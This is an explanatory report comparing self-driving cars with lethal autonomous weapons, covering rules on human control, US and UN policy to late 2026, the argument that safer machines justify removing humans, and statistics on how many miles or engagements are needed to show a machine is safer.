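# The comparison between self-driving cars and lethal autonomous weapons, and where it fails

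## Automated vehicles, autonomous weapons and the rules on human control

People compare self-driving cars with lethal autonomous weapons to argue about when a machine should take over a dangerous task from a person. The case for self-driving cars rests on safety. If a computer crashes less often than a human driver, a law that keeps the human at the wheel causes avoidable deaths. Some people extend this reasoning to war, arguing that once machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers, a rule that keeps lethal force under human control will also cause avoidable deaths. Their opponents reply that driving and killing differ in ways that a count of errors leaves out.

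Automated vehicles and autonomous weapons already exist, and American officials have written rules for both that appear to follow opposite principles. But engineers and soldiers use different words for the human role, and much of the disagreement depends on those words.

### Levels of driving automation

Engineers sort cars by how much of the driving the car does and by who has to step in when something goes wrong. The usual scale, published by the vehicle standards body SAE International, runs from Level 0, where the person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person could, though no car on sale reaches Level 5.

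At Level 2, or assisted driving, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the person must watch the road the whole time, as with Tesla's Autopilot. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the person may look away but must take over when the car signals. Mercedes-Benz put a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, on sale in Germany in 2022, at first for dense motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres an hour. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over, because the car brings itself to a safe stop if it meets a situation outside its limits. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs Level 4 taxis in several American cities with no one in the driver's seat.

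In this report, an automated vehicle is one that performs the whole driving task itself, at least under defined conditions. It is driverless when no person in it has to be ready to take over. A Level 2 car is therefore not an automated vehicle, even if its advertising suggests otherwise, and its crash record reflects the combined performance of the driver and the machine.

### In, on and out of the loop

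Human control over a weapon is usually described by where a person stands in the loop, military writers' term for the chain of decisions that ends in an attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until somebody decides that it should. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, give the example of a Samsung sentry gun that finds its targets through motion detectors but has no autonomous trigger. A human on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself, and can intervene or veto its actions. Many warships carry close-in guns that work this way against incoming missiles. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part after launch. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives onto their source.

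These positions describe how a weapon is used as much as the weapon itself, since a crew can often switch the same gun from manual to automatic fire. They also group together several functions of a weapon system. Firlej and Taeihagh list four (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility) and point out that each can have its own degree of autonomy. A precision-guided bomb moves and detonates by itself, but a person picks its target.

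The levels of driving automation partly match the terms used for human control of weapons. The driver of a Level 2 car is on the loop, and the passenger in a Waymo taxi is out of it. But the passenger has chosen the destination. A person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

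### Why definitions of an autonomous weapon differ

From here on, an autonomous weapon means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. This is close to the US Defense Department's wording. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) call it the standard view and count the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch among those who share it. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a human supervisor can veto its attacks, so the ships' guns are included. It also doesn't have to use artificial intelligence. Lundgren and Wood note that the definition covers missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar, and even landmines, all of which armies have had for decades. A remotely piloted drone isn't covered if the pilot decides whether to attack.

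Other definitions are much stricter. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose this definition so that it could make that declaration. They object equally to definitions that make the weapons unacceptable before anyone has considered a particular one. If a system counts as autonomous only when it keeps learning in the field, then almost by definition nobody can test it well enough to use it lawfully.

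Diplomats have a third purpose, to mark out what a treaty might restrict. In 2026 a group of government experts meeting under the United Nations agreed to call a system a *lethal* autonomous weapon if it can find, choose and attack a target, and kill people by doing so, with no operator stepping in. Lundgren and Wood think this description is too broad as well, because it could cover a system built only to destroy objects if the debris falls on a town and kills people.

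The definition of an autonomous weapon determines what evidence is available. Under the strict British definition of 2017, there were no autonomous weapons, and so no record to compare with that of self-driving cars. The broad definition brings in decades of experience, but it covers both landmines and AI-guided drones, and the record of landmines is very little guide to the drones. The broad definition is still better for a comparison with cars, provided that it is clear which weapon each safety claim is about.

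### Four terms from the law of war

Road safety is measured in crashes, injuries and deaths per mile. The nearest unit in war is the engagement, meaning one decision to attack one target and the outcome of that decision. Whether an engagement has gone wrong depends partly on international humanitarian law, the rules on how parties to a conflict may fight. This law already applies to autonomous weapons, with or without a new treaty.

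Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only combatants and military objects, never civilians. Under the rule of proportionality, the civilian harm they expect to cause may not be excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect to gain. Commanders must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

Civilians can be harmed through misidentification or as collateral harm, and the two are easy to confuse in a casualty count. Misidentification means attacking a person or object in the mistaken belief that it is a lawful target, as when a drone crew takes farmers with tools for fighters with rifles. Collateral harm is civilian harm that the attacker foresees or risks, but does not aim to cause, in an attack on a lawful target, as when a missile hits an ammunition store and the blast kills a family next door. Such an attack may be lawful, depending on the harm the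 commander expected and the military importance of the store. Better sensors and software could plausibly reduce misidentification, but they would not by themselves settle how much civilian harm a target's military importance can justify.

### How American policy came to treat the two fields differently

In November 2012, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The first American states began to legislate on automated vehicles the same year. By 2018, the federal Department of Transportation had published AV 3.0, a framework for bringing automated vehicles onto the roads that no longer assumed they need human control. Firlej, a lawyer, and Taeihagh, a public policy scholar, compared the two policies. The Department of Defense had included a human role in its policy even though it was committed to more automation, while the Department of Transportation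 had stopped assuming one was needed. Firlej and Taeihagh considered this difference alongside public attitudes in each field. People feared losing human control over life-and-death decisions in weapons, but hoped automated cars would make life better.

The contrast is less sharp on a closer reading. Under the Directive, designers must build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials avoided the word "control" because it could suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. Their delegation to the UN expert talks argued that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve whatever the weapon recommends has a kind of control but exercises hardly any judgement. The delegation also held that people can exercise judgement through automation.

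Firlej and Taeihagh divide the rules into those on direct control and those on indirect control. Direct control concerns how far the machine depends on a person while it is running, for example whether an operator can override it. Indirect control concerns how much people can trust the machine's performance. The Directive relies mostly on indirect control, through hardware and software checks, realistic trials and user training. It also requires direct control if a weapon cannot complete an engagement in line with the operator's intentions, in which case the weapon must break off or seek further input from the operator. For road vehicles, some states continued to demand direct control by requiring a safety driver, even as the federal department moved away from it.

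So officials in both fields have used both types, but they differ in the role they give to testing. In transport, a good enough test result can justify removing the driver, whereas defence rules, at least on paper, still require human judgement and use testing to support it. Anyone who wants to apply the argument for self-driving cars to weapons has to show that defence should adopt the transport approach.

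Firlej and Taeihagh's evidence is limited to public documents from 2012 to 2018, and some military rules, including rules of engagement, are secret. One of those documents, AV 3.0, was never formal policy. They studied how officials understood human control, not whether soldiers or drivers exercised it.

### The American rules in late 2026

The latest public version of the Department of Defense's Directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that it revised the 2012 policy without radically changing it, and called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

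People often think the Directive requires more human control than it does. In 2021 an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that existing policy required a human somewhere in the decision to fire. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington research centre CSIS, says he was "simply wrong". In June 2026 a defence official still cited the Directive for the claim that a human operator has always been in the loop, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Directive's wording supports CSIS, because it defines weapons that engage targets without further input from an operator and requires "appropriate" judgement without specifying when someone must exercise it.

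On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days to update the Directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline fell in early September. No new text had been reported by the start of December, so the update may be overdue, though the department could have finished it without publishing it. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the department how it would keep adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops, and what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces.

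In April 2026 the department approved, out of public view, a new edition of its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. Bloomberg journalists later read it, and NDTV carried their report. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a planned move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which in the terms used above is a move from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both accounts can be true, since the official was describing current AI and the quoted passages concern future systems.

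### Britain and the United Nations

Many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", a disputed standard under which people must keep enough understanding of, and influence over, each use of force to be held responsible for it. The phrase does not specify how much is enough, or whether a decision made hours before the attack can qualify.

Britain's standards on human control, as worded, do not require a person to select each target. The Cove, an Australian Army website, sets out two of them. Military guidance of November 2024 calls for "appropriate human oversight", while wider Ministry of Defence policy refers to meaningful human control achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry has also softened its demanding 2017 definition, though in 2022 it still said that it had no armed autonomous aircraft and did not intend to develop any.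 A British government could therefore relax human target selection and claim to have kept to both standards, and any dispute would have to be about what counts as appropriate in a given setting.

The main international forum for rules on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. After more than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons, they met in Geneva in November 2026 for the treaty's Seventh Review Conference. The expert group had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN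 Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations a month earlier. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

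Diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report on the talks, that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the cancellation of some formal sessions. Some observers and former military officials now advise governments to prepare for a separate process outside the UN, where no single state would hold a veto.

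## The argument from road deaths to weapons, premise by premise

The comparison with weapons starts from the claim that once machines drive more safely than people, the law should stop people from driving. Sparrow and Howard, philosophers at Monash University in Australia, defend this claim in *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017).

### Why human driving might become illegal

Engineers tend to begin talks on driverless cars with the number of people who die on the roads, about 1.25 million a year worldwide when Sparrow and Howard were writing. They often add that human error causes more than 90 per cent of crashes, but a machine that avoids human mistakes may make others of its own. Sparrow and Howard still expect driverless cars to become safer eventually. They argue that it is wrong to sell the cars while they are more dangerous than human drivers, but that once they are safer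 for third parties, it should be illegal for a person to drive, because a human driver would then be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot".

The argument is about third parties, such as pedestrians and people in other cars, because Sparrow and Howard accept that individuals arguably have a right to risk their own lives. The right to endanger others without their consent is much weaker. Strong public support for laws against drink-driving suggests that people resent risks that aren't needed for travel. They do tolerate some avoidable danger, since lower speed limits would save lives and few voters demand devices that stop cars from speeding. Sparrow and Howard reply that drivers see a speed limiter as a loss, whereas a self-driving car frees them from a burden, so the public will have less sympathy for someone who refuses to use a self-driving car.

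Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to push the law in this direction. Someone injured by a human driver could argue that the driver was negligent to drive manually when the car had a safer automated system. Carmakers could face claims for offering manual control at all. But most people keep their cars for about ten years, and some enjoy driving, so they think governments are more likely to require new cars to drive themselves than to ban human driving outright.

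A small group of young or reckless drivers causes most road deaths. A machine could therefore be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than most drivers. A careful person who switched to such a car would take on extra risk to benefit others. Consequentialists, who judge a policy by its overall results, would still want the government to promote the car, because fewer people would die in total. Kantians, who put more weight on duties to each individual, might want to wait until it was safer than most drivers, or even than the best. Sparrow and Howard think that engineers would close this gap quickly, and that governments should base their decision on total deaths anyway.

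### The cost of waiting for a nearly perfect car

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American policy institute RAND estimated how many people would die if regulators waited for a much safer self-driving car. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) explains two of the report's 500 scenarios.

In one scenario, Americans can buy automated cars from 2020, when the cars are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. The cars improve until they are about 90 per cent safer in 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80 per cent of miles travelled. By 2070 they have saved about 1.1 million lives. In the other scenario, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are almost perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, but by 2070 the cars have saved 580,000 lives, about half a million fewer than in the first scenario.

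Early introduction saved more lives in the short term in most of the 500 scenarios, and in the long term in all of them. One reason is that the benefits start sooner. Another is the model's assumption that automated cars learn from the miles they drive, so wide use makes them safer faster. If engineers could improve the cars just as quickly without wide use, the death tolls might be about equal, but Kalra and Groves thought this implausible. The assumption is much harder to accept for weapons. An army that fielded a slightly better weapon early to learn from experience would be learning from real attacks, and civilians would suffer from its mistakes.

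The model also starts with a car that is safer than the average driver. It does not show that any real car has reached that level, and RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to find out. Kalra added that a public backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any delay. She thought the right time to introduce the cars was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Her spouse was then president of Nuro, which develops automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the report, which was peer reviewed.

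### From drivers to soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had already made a similar claim about soldiers. In *Ethical robots in warfare* (2009), he argued that engineers can build robots that show no fear, anger, frustration or revenge, and that such robots could ultimately behave more humanely in battle than people. He stressed the word "ultimately". In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he wrote that even imperfect robots could reduce civilian casualties if they did better than human soldiers. He also claimed, in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, that there may be "a moral imperative" to use robots if they can follow the law of war better than people. He opposed banning them before research had settled whether they could.

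A robot also has less reason to shoot first. A soldier who sees a man with a gun may fire because he is afraid of dying, even if the man is a civilian who carries the gun for protection. An army can order a robot to wait until it is more certain, since losing the robot costs only money. The philosopher Erich Riesen makes this point in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an essay on the blog of the American Philosophical Association. He acknowledges that a remotely piloted drone has the same advantage. The argument therefore supports taking soldiers off the battlefield, but does not by itself support removing them from the decision to fire.

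The American law professors Anderson and Waxman (2015) made the link with cars explicit in *Similar Ethical Dilemmas for Autonomous Weapon Systems and Autonomous Self-Driving Cars*. They noted that programmers in both fields may have to decide in advance whom a machine should put at risk. One example is a car that must either hit a school bus or drive its own passengers into a wall, a kind of case Gary Marcus had raised in the *New Yorker* several years earlier. They predicted that people who grow up trusting self-driving cars will demand "as a moral matter" that armies use similar technology to reduce the harms of war. Whether the public would be right to demand this depends largely, they say, on how well the weapons work.

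In *How killer robots will save us all*, published in The Week in 2016, the journalist Paul Waldman wrote that soldiers get tired, confused and angry, and that AI will eventually be better than they are at telling real threats from imagined ones. Once it is, he concluded, a country that doesn't use autonomous weapons will be sacrificing civilians and soldiers. He compared this with car crashes, which killed more than 32,000 Americans in 2014. He argued that people dwell on the rare case in which a machine might kill someone and overlook the many deaths that human drivers already cause. But Waldman gave no figure for civilians who die because soldiers make mistakes, so his readers cannot tell how many lives the weapons might save.

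Defense One's *Think Before You Pledge Not to Build Military AI* also compares the two technologies, and proposes judging autonomous weapons, like self-driving cars, by their "net value". Its main example is the battle for Mosul, where American and Iraqi forces used artillery and heavy bombs to retake the Iraqi city from the Islamic State group while civilians were trapped in the crossfire. A swarm of small drones might instead have searched the buildings for rooms that held men and weapons but no women or children, and attacked with charges about as powerful as a large grenade. Much of the benefit comes from the smaller explosion, so drones with human operators might achieve the same. Another example is a missile that aborts its attack if it detects children near the target. If a person has already chosen the target, the missile adds a safeguard to human control rather than replacing it.

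The most politically prominent version came from Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence. In January 2021 he was vice-chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a government-appointed panel led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Work said autonomous weapons were expected to make fewer mistakes than people in battle, and so to reduce casualties from misidentification. "It is a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis," he added, according to the Reuters report by Dastin and Dave (2021), *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*. He was calling for research into whether the weapons would be safer, a weaker demand than Waldman's. The commission's draft report opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, though it wanted only humans to decide on launching nuclear warheads. Its final report also urged the government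 to reject a ban, on the ground that Russian or Chinese promises would probably be empty, according to The Next Web's *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls* (2021).

Work had spoken more harshly two years earlier, in Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’* (2019). He accused the campaign, a coalition of non-governmental organisations seeking a treaty, of being willing to sacrifice American troops and civilians to prevent a weapon that might never exist. He also said there was no evidence that the United States would use a weapon without supervision. He meant lives that AI could save by helping analysts, artillery crews and pilots find targets more precisely, and he feared that a broadly worded ban would cover such aids. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, answered that it wanted a treaty requiring meaningful human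 control. If the treaty allowed targeting aids, Work's main example would not be a reason to oppose it.

### The six premises

None of these writers sets out every step from safer machines to the end of human control. In full, the argument needs six premises:

1. Evidence shows that machines cause less harm per use than people do.
2. The human benchmark in that comparison is the right one.
3. The result carries over to the real conditions in which people will use the machines.
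4. Use does not grow enough to cancel the gain.
5. Nothing else of moral weight is lost, in who bears the risk, in how the killing happens or in who answers for it.
6. Supervised automation cannot secure the same gain.

The conclusion is that requiring human control costs lives, and that the requirement needs a justification that outweighs them.

"Human control" in the conclusion must mean that a person decides on each engagement, or at least supervises it. The argument has little force against a rule as loose as the American Directive's, which calls for "appropriate" human judgement.

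A "use" in premise 1 is a mile for cars and an engagement for weapons. The human benchmark in premise 2 is less obvious, and supporters of autonomous weapons choose different ones. Arkin compares robots with soldiers under battle stress. Riesen compares them with the average performance of weapons that already have a person in the loop, such as drones. A robot could outperform a soldier under stress and still do worse than a drone crew.

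Premise 4 matters even for cars. Sparrow and Howard cite an estimate that driverless cars could raise total mileage by up to 14 per cent, as older people, disabled people and others who cannot drive travel more. If every car were 10 per cent safer per mile, that much extra travel would more than cancel the gain. Kalra and Groves allowed for changes in mileage and still found that early introduction saved more lives in the long run. None of the arguments for autonomous weapons above includes an estimate of how many more attacks armies would carry out.

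If the other five premises are true, a rule requiring human control leads to more deaths whether or not premise 5 is true. Someone who rejects premise 5 can accept this and still defend the rule by arguing that it protects something important enough to justify those deaths, but that defence is not open to anyone who accepts all six premises. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, published a reply of this kind to Work's commission, arguing that the moral imperative may be to exclude autonomous weapons that target people directly, because many people believe that an algorithm should not decide who lives or dies.

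Premise 6 is necessary because, even if a machine is safer than a person, the two together would do better still if the person could catch the machine's mistakes without adding any. Sparrow and Howard argue that this will not work in cars. Someone who supervises a car that is 99.9 per cent reliable soon stops paying attention, and then needs at least two seconds, and possibly more than 30, to understand the situation again. People who seldom drive also lose the skill they would need to take over. The car could track the driver's gaze and slow down whenever it wandered, but then the driver would have to watch the road all the time and might as well be driving.

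That reasoning applies only partly to weapons. Sparrow and Howard accept that trained professionals such as airline pilots can stay attentive to some extent, and the same may be true of weapon crews. Their point about convenience has no equivalent in war, since armies don't buy weapons to give the operators free time. Defenders of the comparison have to show instead that supervision makes a weapon too slow, depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam, or adds more errors than it removes.

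Riesen's own argument does not need premise 1 in this form. He holds that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death, psychological harm or guilt. He argues that the state should therefore use an autonomous weapon even if it follows the law of war only as well as a weapon with a person in the loop. This standard is easier to meet, but it weakens the comparison with cars. Sparrow and Howard would prohibit human driving because it endangers third parties, whereas an autonomous weapon that performs only equally well makes third parties no safer.

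### If machines become safer

Most of these authors argue that armies should use autonomous weapons if the weapons cause less harm than people do. Arkin writes about what robots may ultimately achieve, Work presents a hypothesis, and Waldman describes a point that AI had not yet reached. Riesen leaves open whether engineers can solve the technical problems. A reader can therefore accept the conditional claim and still oppose every autonomous weapon that exists today.

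The claim that machines are already safer needs its own evidence. For driving, researchers can at least examine the crash record of driverless taxis. Writers who apply the argument to weapons offer no comparable count of engagements with and without human control. They base their optimism on the known failings of soldiers and on expected progress in AI. Both are relevant, but soldiers' failings show only that there is room for improvement.

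The conditional claim gives some support to research, because nobody can find out whether a weapon would protect civilians without developing and testing it. But research can do harm even if the first weapon works well. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Breaking Defense that technology developed for a national military could spread to terrorists and ruthless regimes, who might use swarms of cheap drones for mass killing. He exempted undersea weapons and fighter aircraft from this objection, and suggested that Work propose treaty language that would allow the uses he considered beneficial while preventing weapons of mass destruction. Russell's objection to drone swarms would stand even if a professional army could use them with a low error rate.

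### The charge of a double standard

Many philosophers who write about autonomous weapons oppose them, while those who write about driverless cars tend to look for ways to make the cars acceptable. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls this an unjust bias, because "almost every argument" against weapons with no human in the loop also counts against driverless cars.

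Both kinds of machine can malfunction or be hacked. A car in city traffic must understand a police officer's hand signals, allow for drivers who break the rules and notice pedestrians in unexpected places. Dombrovszki doubts that this is any easier than telling a civilian from an armed soldier in uniform. When either machine kills someone by mistake, it may be unclear whether to blame its makers or its user. Scholars hope to solve this problem for cars, but often treat it as a reason to ban the weapons. He concludes that unless someone can point to a morally relevant difference, people should either welcome both technologies or rule out both.

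The charge is fair against anyone who treats the mere possibility of malfunction as decisive against weapons but ignores it for cars. But some of his parallels are weak. He says that autonomous weapons would operate only in militarised zones and so would probably not endanger civilians, yet the fighting in Mosul took place in a city full of civilians. He argues that everyone in a war has an interest in a clear distinction between combatants and civilians, although he also mentions guerrillas, who wear no uniforms. When he discusses the worry that autonomous weapons would make wars more likely, he compares them with gunpowder and the steam engine instead of cars, which shows at most that they resemble earlier military inventions.

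An objection can also apply to both machines but be stronger against one. Uncertainty about blame is more serious for a machine that someone sends out to kill than for one that kills only when something goes wrong. Dombrovszki examines one objection meant to apply only to weapons, that killing in war requires acting for the right reasons, and finds it unconvincing. But he also says that the trade-off between risks and benefits is what matters. That trade-off can be different for cars and for weapons. He admits that claims about the safety of either machine are speculative, and says that he is not arguing in favour of the weapons. If he is right, opponents lose some of their reasons for rejecting premise 5, but premises 1 to 4 would still need evidence.

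In *Ensuring Human Control Over Military Robotics* (2015), Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, replied to Jerry Kaplan's suggestion in the *New York Times* that cameras and software could enable a land mine to distinguish a child from an adult or an animal. Wallach pointed out that most mines are underground, where dirt would probably cover the camera. He also objected more broadly that supporters of autonomous weapons think it is enough to describe situations in which a machine might act better than a soldier, which "totally misses the central point".

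Wallach's central question is whether the long-term risks outweigh the short-term benefits. He agrees that robots could save lives in some situations. But he thinks the harm would outweigh the benefits if a robot accidentally started a war, or if a leader invaded a neighbour because he expected to lose no troops. Whether the risks outweigh the benefits overall depends on how likely such a war is, how many people it would kill and how many lives the weapons would otherwise save, and Wallach estimates none of these. Riesen replies that any technology that makes fighting safer could make governments more willing to go to war, and that only evidence can show whether autonomous weapons would do this more than drones.

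Riesen's reply successfully defends autonomous weapons when they are compared with drones, but it does not support the comparison with cars. People may drive further in a safer car, and the deaths on those extra miles will appear in the road statistics. If a government goes to war because it has a safer weapon, other weapons may cause most of the deaths, and records of the safer weapon's own engagements would not include them.

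## How much evidence is needed to show that a machine is safer

Premise 1 says that there is evidence that machines cause less harm per use than people do. This is hard to test because serious harm is rare. Americans drive about 90 million miles for every road death, so a car that has covered a few million miles without killing anyone could still be far more dangerous than a human driver. Statisticians can calculate how long a clean record must be to count as good evidence of safety, and the same calculation applies whether the record is measured in miles or in engagements.

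### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a machine performs a task n times without failing. It may be very reliable, or it may have been lucky. If p is its true failure rate, it has a chance of 1 − p of getting through one trial and a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through all of them, provided that the trials are independent and p stays the same. By convention, statisticians stop accepting luck as an explanation when its chance falls below 5 per cent. The highest failure rate they still accept is therefore the one for which

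(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a machine completes 1,000 trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. An engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below that, but she can't conclude that the machine never fails. A record with no failures therefore shows that a machine is safer than the human benchmark (the rate of harm under human control) only if people would have failed at least about three times in the same number of trials.

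### How far a car has to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the rule of three to American roads. Crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Three divided by that rate is 275 million miles, which is how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

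That is a minimum, because even a very safe fleet will sometimes be in a fatal crash. Once there are deaths to count, the required distance depends mostly on how much safer the cars are. Kalra and Paddock use the formula

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ₁ is the rate for the cars. The number 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 per cent. The number 0.842 gives the test 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement that really exists. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, halving the gap roughly quadruples the distance. A fleet with a death rate 20 per cent below the human one would need about 11 billion miles to prove it. With 5 billion miles, the test would miss the improvement half the time. A fleet only 5 per cent safer would need 215 billion miles, a figure Kalra and Paddock call "almost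 ludicrous".

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so researchers can measure them over shorter distances. Kalra and Paddock's main results are:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, after no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
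| A rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The calculations are optimistic because they treat the human rate as exactly known. The rate changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was 1.12 in 2015, according to later testimony from RAND. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale, and would also need other kinds of test.

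The zero-failure rule is a useful check on early claims. In January 2023 Waymo passed its first million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car), with no reported injuries. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* presents this as further evidence that the cars reduce injuries and deaths. But under the rule, the true rate could still have been as high as 3 injuries per million miles, almost four times the national rate of 0.77. Whether the record counts as evidence depends on the human benchmark. Waymo now uses a benchmark of about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles for streets in its own cities, and the same record would have been just long enough to show that the cars were safer than that.

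### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles. Waymo calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or a death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95 per cent. This implies about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58. Crashes causing any injury and crashes that set off an airbag were each 82 per cent less frequent.

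Three serious crashes are too few to establish Waymo's exact rate, but enough to show that it is below the benchmark. Statisticians usually model rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, which shows how far a count can stray from its long-run average by chance. After a count of three, the 95 per cent range for the long-run average runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Waymo's true rate could therefore be nearly three times the observed rate, but even 8.8 crashes would be 85 per cent below the benchmark of 58. Kalra and Paddock calculated that billions of miles would be needed because they were looking for a 20 per cent improvement in a much rarer outcome.

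Three crashes prove very little when about two were expected. In the summer of 2026, a report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans claimed that Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, rejects the claim and points out that one crash makes up a third of the case. In that crash, a Tesla travelling at 98 miles an hour hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco and killed someone, and one of those cars then bumped an empty, stationary Waymo. If the case consists of three crashes, a rate 1.5 times that of the ride-hail drivers means that they would have had about two over the same distance. A fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would have three or more about a third of the time by chance.

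A record with no serious crashes can also be weak evidence. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles without one. Human drivers there would be expected to have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had none about 15 per cent of the time.

Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. That is roughly where the zero-failure rule begins to be useful, but Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three involving driverless Waymos, two of them before July 2026. The Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three, but Waymo's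 comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. The difference between two fatal crashes and the roughly three expected could easily be chance.

Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together, so that a car that turned injuries into deaths could not look safe. Cars that avoid so many serious crashes probably also avoid deaths, particularly since they have no human driver to drink, speed or look at a phone. But that is an inference from a combined category, and the figures don't yet confirm it for deaths alone.

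### How far the driving record can be trusted

The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 56.7 million rider-only miles driven up to the end of January 2025. It matched the human benchmarks to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations, and divided crashes into eleven types. The 56.7 million miles were enough to show a statistically significant reduction in serious-injury crashes. The largest reduction for any crash type was at intersections, where Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes between vehicles than the human benchmark (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99). No type of crash was significantly more common for Waymo, although a small increase in a rare type could have gone undetected.

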